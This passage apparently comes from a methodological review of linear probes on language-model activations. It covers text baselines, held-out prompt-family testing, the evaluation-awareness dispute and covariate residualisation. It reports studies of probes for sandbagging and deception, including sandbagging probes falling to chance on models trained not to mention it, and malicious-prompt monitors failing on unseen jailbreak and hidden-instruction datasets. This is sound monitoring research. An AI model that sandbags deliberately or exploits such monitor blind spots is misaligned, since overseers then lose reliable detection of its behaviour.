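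The baselines are still far simpler than the model they are compared with. A language model that reads the query and classifies it would be a more sophisticated baseline, though not necessarily a more accurate one. Choo and colleagues gave the probed models four worked examples and asked them to classify the 920 ordinary queries. Llama got 68.04% right, less than any of the trained text classifiers. According to *Telling FIBS*, safety research comparing probes with monitors that read text has had mixed results. Probes matched or beat such monitors at predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its response would be safe, but access to activations did not help an AI agent that audits other models.

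### Who wrote the text

A baseline can also beat the probe. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) fitted probes to tell human-written from AI-written German texts. The four baselines used word n-grams, character n-grams, 14 surface statistics and averaged input embeddings, with the same cross-validation as the probes.

The hardest texts to classify were 300 chat messages, 61 by students and 239 by two AI models. Laubrock cut each message to its first 25 words because the human and AI messages differed in length. The study reports scores as d′, a measure from psychology that is zero at chance:

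d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

| Predictor | d′ | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word n-grams | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| Averaged input embeddings | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 0.83 |

Word frequencies gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Laubrock concludes that the cues are largely ordinary regularities of vocabulary and style. A good probe score on these texts is therefore not evidence that the models have a special ability to recognise AI writing.

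Inferring that the probes use the same cues as the word counter is a further step, and another of Laubrock's experiments shows why it can fail. Laubrock trained OLMo 2 7B on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news article, then asked it about the chat messages. For comparison, Laubrock also scored the chats with a probe fitted to the original model's activations on news and a word n-gram classifier fitted to the same news. The probe and the classifier both ranked the chats in the wrong direction, to a similar degree (d′ of −0.44 and −0.53).

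Despite these similar scores, the two predictors ranked individual messages differently. The trained model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores and 0.32 with the n-gram classifier's. The correlation with the probe was still 0.63 after controlling for the n-gram scores, while the correlation with the n-gram scores fell to 0.06 after controlling for the probe's. So the probe picked up features of the text that mattered for the model's answers and that word n-grams largely missed.

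### Adding the baseline instead of subtracting it

A comparison of two separate scores can therefore miss what the activations contribute. Hewitt and colleagues propose fitting one predictor on the baseline's features alone and another on those features together with the activations:

gain = score(baseline + activations) − score(baseline)

Suppose the words determine a binary label in 90 of 100 examples and give no information about it in the other 10, while the activations encode the label only in those 10. A predictor that guesses when it lacks information would average 95% accuracy from the words and 55% from the activations. Subtracting the first accuracy from the second gives −40 points, as if the activations were useless. But using both gives 100%, 5 points more than the words alone.

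For RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, subtracting the input embeddings' score from the activations' score suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. Hewitt and colleagues instead probed the activations and input embeddings together. They found that only the information already available from the embeddings fades, while the information that depends on context persists into deeper layers.

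For Tayebi Arasteh's medical claims, adding the activations to the word-based predictor did not improve it for any of the 22 models, which confirmed the result of the simpler test.

Neither a gain nor the lack of one from adding activations to a text baseline is conclusive. A gain can come from a text cue that the baseline measures badly and the activations capture well, such as a rare word outside the baseline's vocabulary. And when data are scarce, thousands of extra coordinates can make a predictor worse even if some of them are informative.

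### When the text states the behaviour

Some texts mention the behaviour that the probe should detect. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo, Neelappa and Raval examined probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. They filtered out tokens that give the behaviour away, for instance in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning. This filtering is already standard practice in tests of monitors that read a model's output.

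In the latest version of the paper, filtering lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points across the three behaviours, depending on the setting (the figures differ between versions). Boxo, Neelappa and Raval also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it.

| Behaviour | AUROC on unfiltered text | AUROC on models trained not to mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

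The sandbagging probe was at chance on models that did not mention their sandbagging, which are the models where an activation monitor would be most useful. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the missing text. Training a model not to mention something also changes its weights, which could shift its activations away from those the probe was trained on. Losses also vary widely, and a loss of 8 points would leave most of a good probe's score intact.

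### Evidence or confound

Whether explicit text counts as a confound depends on the purpose of the probe. If the system prompt instructs a model to underperform, a probe can score well by detecting the instruction. The researcher wrote that instruction to produce examples of sandbagging, and it would be absent from the prompt of a model that sandbags without being told to. The instruction is therefore a confound for a probe meant to catch such a model.

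If a model writes in its reasoning that it will answer wrongly on purpose, that is real evidence of sandbagging, and a monitor should use it. But a monitor that reads the text could find the same sentence without a probe. The probe might take less compute, but its success in such cases would not show that it can detect sandbagging that the model never mentions.

For some labels, the wording is part of the definition. Choo and colleagues use a request's explicit verbs to decide whether it changes the world, so "find a hotel" does not count even if the user means to book one. Similarly, slurs are part of what makes a text toxic, so a toxicity probe that responds to them is detecting part of what it is meant to detect, unlike a deception probe that responds to dialogue format.

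Removing predictive words can therefore also remove the property being probed. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. The probes clearly depended on those words. But a probe with no usable signal would score about 0.5, so a score near zero means that something in the edited prompts still separated the two classes.

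A cleaner test in the same study uses pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that share a vocabulary. The prompts keep their intent, but counting words does not help tell them apart. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on these prompts, while probes trained on such pairs did substantially better in a small pilot.

A text-only baseline can rely on a confound as well. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues fitted a sandbagging detector to text embeddings. It caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the data mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. If a probe and a text-only baseline score equally well on data like these, both may have learned to identify the model, and neither score would show that deception can be detected from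 the text.

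## Testing probes on prompt families they were not trained on

A probe and a text-only baseline can both score well by identifying a prompt's source. Testing on a held-out prompt family is meant to detect this, because a probe that has only learned to identify its training sources should do badly on a family it was not trained on.

### Random, grouped and leave-one-family-out splits

Suppose a researcher has 600 prompts, 100 from each of six datasets, and each dataset contains five paraphrases of each of 20 questions. The researcher could divide these prompts into training and test data in several ways.

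- A random split shuffles all 600 prompts and fits the probe on, say, 480 of them. Almost every test prompt then has a paraphrase in the training data that the probe can recognise.
- A grouped split shuffles the 120 questions and keeps the paraphrases of each question together. Recognising a question no longer helps, but all six datasets still appear on both sides, so recognising a dataset does.
- A leave-one-family-out split sets aside a whole dataset, fits the probe on the other 500 prompts and scores it on the 100 set aside. The researcher repeats this until each dataset has been the held-out one.

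The held-out family must also play no part in any other choice, such as how to scale the activations, which layer to use and where to set the cut-off. Otherwise the probe's score benefits from information about a family that is supposed to be unseen.

A prompt family can be a template, a dataset, a topic or a type of task, and this choice determines which cues the test can expose.

| Held-out family | Cues that no longer help | Cues that may still help |
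|---|---|---|
| Template | The wording and layout of that template | Topic and data source |
| Dataset | The habits of one set of authors, one layout | Anything common to similar datasets |
| Topic | The vocabulary of that subject | Template and layout |
| Type of task | The usual form of that task | Instructions that all the tasks share |

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) uses probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. Many of the texts come from exams that set a particular topic, so topic and proficiency level are correlated within a collection, and a probe can predict the level from the topic. The researchers therefore tested the probes on whole collections held out from training. They point out that this does not prevent a probe from learning the topic during training, but only lowers its test score if it does.

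### How mixing families inflates a score

Researchers often pool the scores from all families and compute a single AUROC. This AUROC can be high even if the probe can't distinguish the classes within any family.

Suppose family A has 100 prompts, 90 of them positive, and family B has 100 prompts, 10 of them positive. A probe that detects only the family scores every prompt in A as 1 and every prompt in B as 0. The 100 positive and 100 negative prompts form 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative.

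| Positive example from | Negative example from | Pairs | Pairs counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 8,100 |
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 (ties count half) |
| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 (ties count half) |
| B | A | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 9,000 / 10,000 = 0.90. Every pair within A or within B is a tie, so the AUROC in each family is 0.5.

Pooling scores from a leave-one-family-out test can also make a probe look worse than it is. For example, a probe that has learned nothing might always output the share of positives in its training data. It then gives every prompt in A a score of 0.1 when trained on B, and every prompt in B a score of 0.9 when trained on A. The pooled AUROC is 0.10, although the AUROC within each family is 0.5. Weighting the two classes equally during fitting removes this effect, but probes fitted on different data can still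 differ in the scale of their scores. Computing the AUROC within each held-out family avoids both problems, provided that the family contains positive and negative examples.

### Malicious prompts from unseen datasets

The choice of split can matter a lot for probes that detect malicious prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, then held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn. The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the end of the user's message.

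| Model | Pooled AUROC, five-fold cross-validation | Pooled AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The official test splits did not reveal the problem because they come from the same sources as the training data. On the splits for six of the datasets, the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997.

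Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so for these, identifying the dataset is enough to predict the label. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Based on the dataset sizes and mixtures that Fomin lists, scoring each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would give a pooled AUROC of about 0.97. A probe could therefore get most of the way from chance to 0.996 without detecting attacks.

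However, single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap. Half the prompts in the jayavibhav dataset are malicious, so recognising the dataset does not help the probe predict the label. Yet its accuracy fell from 94.5% on the official test split to 69.1% when Fomin held out the entire dataset from training. On SafeGuard, another mixed dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

The cause of the remaining gap is less clear. Fomin looked for shortcuts by fitting a classifier on sparse autoencoder features and measuring how much of each feature's weight survives when a dataset is missing:

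r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j when the classifier is fitted on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 lost at least half their weight when a particular dataset was left out. But removing those 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that they cause the gap.

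Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. "Malicious" covers a request for bomb-making instructions, a trick to obtain a password and a hidden command in an email, and a probe that has learned to detect some of these won't necessarily detect the others. Datasets may also use different labeling rules.

Holding out whole categories of attack tests this more directly. Accuracy on plain harmful requests was 71.1% when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when both datasets of that kind were held out. The two datasets have similar activations, so training on one had prepared the probe for the other. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, holding out the category instead of the dataset lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. On one email dataset, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the related datasets were also held out.

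Two details slightly inflate the held-out scores. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer that did best on the held-out datasets. An audit also found that 10.5% of prompts, all benign, were exact duplicates across datasets, so some held-out prompts had copies in the training data.

### Lost ranking or a shifted threshold

A probe can fail on a new prompt family in two ways that accuracy alone can't distinguish. Its scores may all shift up or down while still separating the classes, or they may stop separating the classes. We can illustrate this with two held-out families of six prompts each and a fixed threshold of 0.5.

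| Family | Benign scores | Malicious scores | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 50% | 1.00 |
| D | 0.05, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.90 | 50% | 0.67 |

In family C, moving the threshold to 0.15 makes every answer correct, but in family D no threshold gets more than four of the six right. A failure like the one in family C is not evidence that the probe has stopped detecting the property. It still matters for a deployed monitor, because finding the new threshold usually takes labelled examples from the new family.

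Fomin found both kinds of failure. The best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, and lowering the single threshold used for all datasets from 0.5 to 0.01 improved the overall result. But a new threshold can't improve the ranking of examples within a dataset. AUROC, which measures that ranking, varied across the six mixed datasets from 0.994 for SafeGuard to 0.655 for BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code.

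*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. It compared five probes that differ in how many tokens they read and how they combine information from those tokens. Only seven of the held-out datasets contained both classes, so the AUROCs below were computed on those seven. The last column gives the share of malicious prompts a probe catches when the threshold is set separately for each dataset to allow a 1% false-alarm rate.

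| Probe | Mean AUROC within a dataset | Pooled AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last user token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 38.9% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 44.3% |
| MLP, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 40.6% |
| Attention-weighted, all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 | 46.3% |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 44.3% |

In ordinary cross-validation, the linear probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 97.4% of attacks. On held-out datasets, its AUROC fell to 0.814, and even the best mean AUROC was only 0.918.

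For the MLP and the attention-weighted probe, the pooled AUROC is about ten points lower than the mean AUROC within datasets. David and colleagues attribute this to scores that are not comparable between held-out datasets. But even with the right threshold for each dataset (last column), the probes miss more than half of the attacks, so they have also lost much of their ability to rank attacks above benign prompts within a dataset. Results vary widely between datasets. At a 1% false alarm rate, the linear probe caught 93.5% of attacks in SafeGuard and 0.5% in AgentDojo, although AgentDojo has only a few dozen benign prompts for setting the threshold.

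A probe's accuracy on a held-out dataset also depends on which other datasets it was trained on. When OpenOrca, a collection of harmless instructions, was held out, the linear probe in the 17-dataset study classified 98.0% of OpenOrca prompts correctly. The linear probe in the 29-dataset study classified 60.9% correctly, using the same model and layer. The fitting procedures differed slightly, but the main difference was the mix of training data.

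### When holding out a family costs nothing

Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, found no drop in performance on unseen prompt families. Their probe detects whether a piece of evidence bears on a particular causal question. In one of their examples, researchers study how smart meters affect electricity use by randomly assigning reminder letters to get some households to install one. The letters reduce electricity use even in homes that cannot install a meter, because they contain energy-saving tips. This finding undermines the study if the question is whether the tips affect electricity use directly, but it is irrelevant if the question is whether pressure from landlords does.

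Kong and Li wrote 49 pairs of prompts in which the evidence is identical and only the question differs. The correct label is "favours" or "challenges" for one prompt and "wrong target" for the other. A pair counts as recovered only if the probe labels both prompts correctly, so a probe that detects only favourable or unfavourable wording recovers none.

The pairs fall into nine families, one for each kind of diagnostic, such as weak instruments or attrition in randomised trials. A Qwen2.5-7B probe trained on all nine families had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each label) of 0.659. When the tested family was left out of the training data, balanced accuracy was 0.673. Both versions recovered 21 of the 49 pairs. The best text-only baseline recovered four, and a classifier using the model's scores for the answer options recovered eight.

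This is good evidence that the probe does not depend on the stock phrases of one type of diagnostic, but weaker evidence that it detects causal relevance. All nine families share a prompt template, and in some pairs the "wrong target" question names something different from the evidence, such as ninth-grade mathematics when the evidence concerns sixth-grade mathematics. The probe could classify such pairs in any family by checking whether words in the question match words in the evidence. The text baselines are poorly suited to making that comparison, so their low scores do not rule out this explanation. Other pairs differ more subtly, for example in which causal effect the study estimates.

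A held-out family can also be too easy to be informative. *Before Attention Sinks Form* predicts when a model will start directing a large share of its attention to the first token. It compares a predictor that uses current attention with one that also uses summaries of the hidden states, holding out five prompt families in turn on the model GLM-Z1. The metric is average precision, which equals 1 when every positive example ranks above every negative one.

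On the reasoning family, both predictors scored exactly 1, the maximum. The hidden states therefore added no gain, but no method could have, so this family should be counted as neither a failure nor a success.

The results for the other families should also be examined separately. For predicting a sink in the very next layer, the average gain over the five families was 0.150, but one family gained 0.760. The gains of the other four summed to roughly zero, and the median gain was zero. For predicting a sink within the next three layers, the average gain was smaller, at 0.087, but every family with room to improve did improve. The paper therefore does not claim that the effect holds for every family of prompts.

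### The dispute over evaluation awareness

Researchers have debated prompt format most directly in work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that Llama-3.3-70B represents this difference internally.

Their preferred probe came from 203 short questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. Each question appeared once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They averaged the activations at the answer token for each version and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. To score a new prompt, they measured how far each token's activation lies along this direction and took the mean.

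The study's strongest feature is that both versions in each training pair contain the same question, so the probe could not learn from these pairs what a benchmark looks like.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which contains prompts from tests and prompts from ordinary use. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They then applied the probe to other benchmarks and collections of requests, and to four datasets that safety researchers use to test for deception. It classified 37% to 100% of the prompts in each of those four as tests. They concluded that the probe had learned "meaningful evaluation awareness features" and that current safety tests may look artificial to models.

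The test data are a weakness because the evaluation prompts in the other collections come from benchmarks and the deployment prompts from ordinary requests, so a probe that detects the form of a benchmark would also do well. The two baselines each reduce a prompt's form to a single number, so they are a weak test of whether the probe relies on form. Format could also have influenced the choice of layer, because Nguyen and colleagues tried all 80 layers and kept the one that scored best on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which they also used to set the threshold. They noticed that the prompts classified as tests tended to have more structure, and that the probe mistook some users' mathematics questions for tests.

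Devbunova separated format from context by crossing two contexts with two formats, then trained the standard probe on only the first and third rows of the table below and the paired probe on all four.

| Context | Format | Source | Standard probe: called evaluation | Paired probe: called evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Casual | First lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
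| Deployment | Casual | ShareGPT conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | ShareGPT prompts, rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classifies prompts by their format in every row. It classifies user prompts as evaluation when they look like a benchmark, and evaluation prompts as deployment when they are casually written.

Devbunova also ruled out formality as the standard probe's cue. The probe classified almost none of the user prompts as evaluation after Devbunova rewrote them in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 95%, so the leaked answers had been hiding part of the effect. The pattern was nearly identical at every layer the study reports in full.

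Length was not the cue either, because Devbunova had matched the user prompts to the benchmark questions by length, using 30 bins and 1,076 prompts of each kind.

Devbunova's results show that a probe can rely almost completely on format and still pass a test that compares benchmarks with ordinary requests. They do not show that the probe from Nguyen and colleagues did so. Devbunova studied a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and fitted a logistic regression directly on benchmark questions and user prompts, without the "yes" and "no" pairs that Nguyen and colleagues used.

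A probe that detects lettered options does not show that the model has concluded from them that it is being tested. Format could still be a legitimate cue, because a multiple-choice question with four lettered options usually is a test, and a model that recognises tests this way might change its behaviour just as much as one that reasons about its situation. The rewritten prompts count as deployment only because of where they came from, and a person might also take them for test questions.

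### Did the paired probe learn context?

Devbunova takes the improvement on rewritten prompts as a sign that the paired probe "successfully learns the underlying concept", but under this design the probe could also have improved in several easier ways.

Data source is one confound, because only the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The rewriting changed a prompt's format but was meant to preserve its content. If users often ask for help with code or marketing, for instance, the rewritten questions will still be about those topics, while the benchmark questions are about school subjects, so a probe could separate them by topic. It could also detect the style of DeepSeek-V3, which wrote every prompt in the benchmark-format deployment group and none in the other three.

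Length may again be a confound, because only the two groups used to train the standard probe were matched for length. The evaluation prompts tend to be shorter in both formats. The MuTual lines are shorter than the user prompts, and the real benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten prompts.

Testing could not reveal any of this, because the test data were a random fifth of the same pool and shared every source with the training data. A plain random split can also separate a user prompt from its rewritten version, putting one in the training data and the other in the test data.

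In the study's one test on new sources, Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. Because the prompts come from benchmarks, a probe for evaluation context might be expected to flag at least some. However, many are plain requests that a malicious user could also send, and the text may contain no sign of a test. Whatever the explanation, the study has no case in which the paired probe identified evaluation prompts from a source outside its training data.

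A better test would use several sources for each of the four combinations of context and format, and hold out one evaluation source and one deployment source together. The probe would then have to classify new material in both formats.

Later studies have changed the training data more than the test data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether they present the speaker as a real user or an AI evaluator. The pairs came from earlier work on a model deliberately trained to behave differently under evaluation. The direction separated WildChat conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models.

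As in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the probe has little opportunity to learn format during fitting. But the two test classes again come from different datasets, and the AUROC was below chance at several layers, so picking the best layer may favour one where the direction happens to line up with the differences between WildChat and MASK. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) applies the method of Nguyen and colleagues to 11 models, with the same 203 pairs and the same test dataset, so the additional models make the score more reliable but don't clarify what it measures.

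Other work suggests that the answer may depend on the model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, in the small model Gemma-3-1B, most of the features that differed strongly between test and deployment prompts corresponded to formatting, such as digits and capital letters. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that, among models with up to 14 billion parameters, larger ones depend less on format. If that trend continues, a result for an 8-billion-parameter model may not apply to one with 70 billion, and both sides of the dispute could be right about the models they studied.

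### What a failure or a success supports

When a probe fails on a new prompt family, the safest conclusion is that this probe, fitted to this data, did not find something that generalizes to that family. The activations may still encode the property, as they did when Jayabahu's truth probe failed on rival trials.

When a probe fails on a new prompt family, a natural next step is to add some examples from that family to the training data and test the probe on another family it was not trained on. If it now succeeds there, a more general direction was available that the original data did not single out. Testing only on more examples from the family that was added would be less informative, because a probe with thousands of coordinates can learn a separate cue for each family in its training data.

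If the probe keeps failing, the property may take different forms in different prompt families. A lie told to win a game and a lie told on instruction might not share a single direction. The test can't distinguish this case from one in which the model does not represent deception at all.

Success on a new prompt family rules out the possibility that a probe relies only on cues peculiar to the training families, but it may still rely on cues that all the families share. Suppose that in each of ten deception datasets, a system prompt tells the model either to lie or to be honest. A probe that detects only this instruction would pass all ten held-out tests, and adding an eleventh dataset of the same kind would not rule this out.

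The number of families also limits how strong the evidence from a success can be, however many prompts each family contains. In a test on five families, a method with no real advantage that was equally likely to gain or lose on each would still gain on all five one time in 32. That figure assumes the families are independent, which they rarely are, since researchers reuse one another's datasets and templates.

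A held-out family is most useful when it removes a cue that the researcher suspects the probe relies on. For the ten deception datasets, one small set in which models lie without being told to would be a harder test than many more datasets with the same kind of system prompt.

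## Removing covariates from the activations before probing

Testing on a held-out prompt family requires prompts in which the suspected cue is absent or no longer predicts the label. Researchers without such prompts can try to remove the cue from the activations instead. The usual method is residualisation, which predicts the activations from the covariates by regression and gives the probe only the residuals, the part left unpredicted. Brain-imaging researchers call this confound regression, and much of the evidence about how it fails comes from their field.

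### The procedure

Let H be a table of activations with one row per example and one column per coordinate. Let C be a table with the same rows, containing a column of ones and a column for each covariate, such as prompt length or number of answer options. A category such as data source gets a column for every source but one, with a 1 for examples from that source and a 0 for all others. Linear regression finds the coefficients B that bring CB as close as possible to H:

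H ≈ CB, where B = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀH

In each fold of the cross-validation, the researcher then takes four steps:

1. Compute B from the training examples only.
2. Subtract CB from the training activations.
3. Subtract CB from the test activations, using the test examples' own covariates but the same B.
4. Fit a new probe on the training residuals and score it on the test residuals.

A new probe has to be trained on the residuals because the old one may put most of its weight on directions that carry no information after the regression. The old probe's score would then understate the information left in the residuals.

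Snoek and colleagues explain why giving the covariates to the probe as extra inputs does not control for them. Covariates that correlate with the label tend to raise the probe's score, and you can't tell from a single score how much came from the covariates and how much from the activations.

### What the regression removes

Suppose the label y and a covariate c each take the values +1 and −1 equally often and have correlation ρ. We can calculate what is left of different activation coordinates after regressing them on c.

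- A coordinate equal to c has a slope of 1, so its residual is c − c = 0.
- A coordinate equal to y has a slope of ρ, so its residual is y − ρc, which has variance 1 − ρ².
- A coordinate that mixes the two, ay + bc, has a slope of aρ + b, so its residual is a(y − ρc).

The regression removes the covariate's own contribution, b, however large it is. It also removes part of the property's contribution, because it attributes everything the property and the covariate share to the covariate. At ρ = 1 the label and the covariate are the same column of numbers, so a coordinate that encodes the property and one that encodes the covariate are identical before the regression and both zero after it.

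For ρ between 0 and 1, y − ρc still always has the same sign as y. At ρ = 0.6, for example, the residual is ±0.4 for the 80% of examples in which label and covariate agree, and ±1.6 for the rest. Real activations also vary for other reasons, and that variation can easily hide a signal of 0.4. The table shows the accuracy of a probe that reads a single coordinate with added random noise of standard deviation 1.

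| ρ | Property coordinate: before | After | Covariate coordinate: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 71% | 70% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 56% | 81% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 84% | 50% |

At ρ = 0.6, residualisation lowers the property coordinate's accuracy by 13 points, even though that coordinate never contained the covariate. Such a drop is therefore not in itself evidence that a probe was relying on the covariate. A score that stays above chance is more informative, because the covariate coordinate's accuracy falls to 50% at every value of ρ.

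### Regressing on the whole dataset

Many researchers have computed B from all the data before splitting the residuals into training and test sets. Snoek and colleagues showed that this can push accuracy below chance.

The clearest case is a covariate identical to the label. Regressing it out of the whole dataset makes the two classes' average activations exactly equal. By chance, the positive examples in the training folds will still average slightly higher than the negative ones on some coordinates, so the positive examples in the test fold must average lower on those coordinates. If the test fold holds a fifth of the data, the gap there is four times as large and in the opposite direction. The probe therefore learns a difference from the training folds that is reversed in the test fold.

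In Snoek and colleagues' simulations with random features, accuracy fell further below chance as the covariate's correlation with the label rose and as the number of features grew. With 1,000 features and a covariate identical to the label, accuracy was 0%. Computing B separately in each fold brought accuracy back to chance in every condition. Probes have thousands of coordinates, so they are in the range where it matters most whether B is computed separately in each fold.

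The team also tried both versions on brain scans of 217 people, predicting gender while controlling for brain size. Without any control, scores were up to about 0.85, where chance was 0.5. Predictions from brain size alone reached about 0.8. Regression on the whole dataset gave scores significantly below chance in many analyses, while the fold-wise version gave about 0.7. In *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, More (2020) also prefers the fold-wise version for predicting sex from brain scans, but reports mixed results when the confound's distribution differed between datasets.

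This bias casts doubt on Todd and colleagues' warning about confounds in decoding, because they regressed reaction time out of the whole dataset. Snoek and colleagues suggest that this regression may have removed the evidence for task rules. Woolgar and colleagues adjusted for reaction time earlier in the analysis, which avoided the bias, and still found widespread decoding.

Another remedy is to discard examples until the covariate no longer correlates with the label. This has the opposite bias, inflating accuracy. When Snoek and colleagues discarded 46% of the participants in one set of scans, performance often went up, although the classifier had less data and had lost a useful cue. The discarded participants tended to be hard to classify. In a simulated dataset that Snoek and colleagues chose to show the effect clearly, discarding examples raised accuracy from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier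 got 75% of the discarded examples wrong, compared with 20% of the rest.

They conclude that matching is unsuitable for controlling confounds, even when researchers do it before collecting data. Their simulations support a narrower claim, because scores after matching rose above the uncorrected ones only when the covariate accounted for a small part of the signal. Still, matching prompts by length, as Devbunova did, could inflate scores in the same way if it leaves out the difficult prompts.

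Fold-wise regression has also produced results worse than chance. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, predicted the age of 9,302 people from brain scans, with head movement in the scanner as the confound. The average error was 4.82 years without correction and 8.23 years after fold-wise regression, worse than the 7.12 years they got with shuffled ages. They attribute this to the regression removing variance that age and movement share. That explanation seems incomplete, because regression on the whole dataset gave an error of only 4.95 years. With so many participants, the two methods should estimate almost the same coefficients and remove almost the same variance.

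### The study of reasoning modes

Sahoo and colleagues give the most dramatic example of residualisation applied to a language model. They asked whether the 40-layer Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction (applying rules to reach a necessary conclusion), induction (generalising from observed patterns) and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some evidence).

They took 250 questions for each kind from a separate benchmark and labelled every question by its source.

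| Label | Benchmark | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0 | 4 |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge | 4 |
| Abduction | αNLI | 2 |

All the questions used the same prompt template. A logistic regression on the last prompt token's activation at layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels differ only in name.

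Sahoo and colleagues then regressed the activations on source, number of answer options and length of the model's response. A new probe on the residuals scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format entirely drives the original separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

But this fall was guaranteed, whatever the model represents. Source and label coincide, so this is the case of ρ = 1. Least-squares regression with the source among the covariates leaves residuals that average exactly zero within each source, and therefore within each class. Logistic regression can learn nothing from such data. To see why, take two classes and write yᵢ = 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Let rᵢ be the example's residuals and pᵢ the probability that the probe assigns to "positive". The slope of the probe's loss with respect to its weights is

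Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) rᵢ

If all the weights are zero, every example gets the same probability, p, equal to the share of positive examples. The sum is then p times the total of all the residuals minus the total for the positive examples. Both totals are zero, so the slope is zero. The loss of a logistic regression is convex, so a point with zero slope minimizes it. The trained probe therefore has zero weights and makes the same prediction for every example. The same argument applies to three classes, where a constant prediction is right a third of the time if the classes are equal in size.

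The outcome would have been the same even if Qwen had represented deduction perfectly. A researcher can check for this in advance by adding an artificial coordinate to the activations, equal to the label plus some noise, and running the whole procedure. If the probe on the residuals can't detect this added signal, it could not have detected a real one either.

The guarantee is exact for ordinary least squares, but Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, whose penalty leaves a small part of the differences between classes. With 250 examples per class and a penalty strength of 1, for instance, at most about 0.4% of each difference would remain. They acknowledge that regressing out the source columns may remove genuine signal, and they propose regressing out only option count and response length in future work.

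Another of their figures appears to be wrong. They report that a classifier using only the number of answer options reached 33.3% accuracy, and take this as confirmation that option count is easy to exploit. But 33.3% is chance, which would confirm the opposite. The correct figure should be 66.7%. Every question with two options is abductive, which gives 250 correct answers. The other 500 questions are half deductive and half inductive, so calling them all deductive gives another 250, for a total of 500 out of 750.

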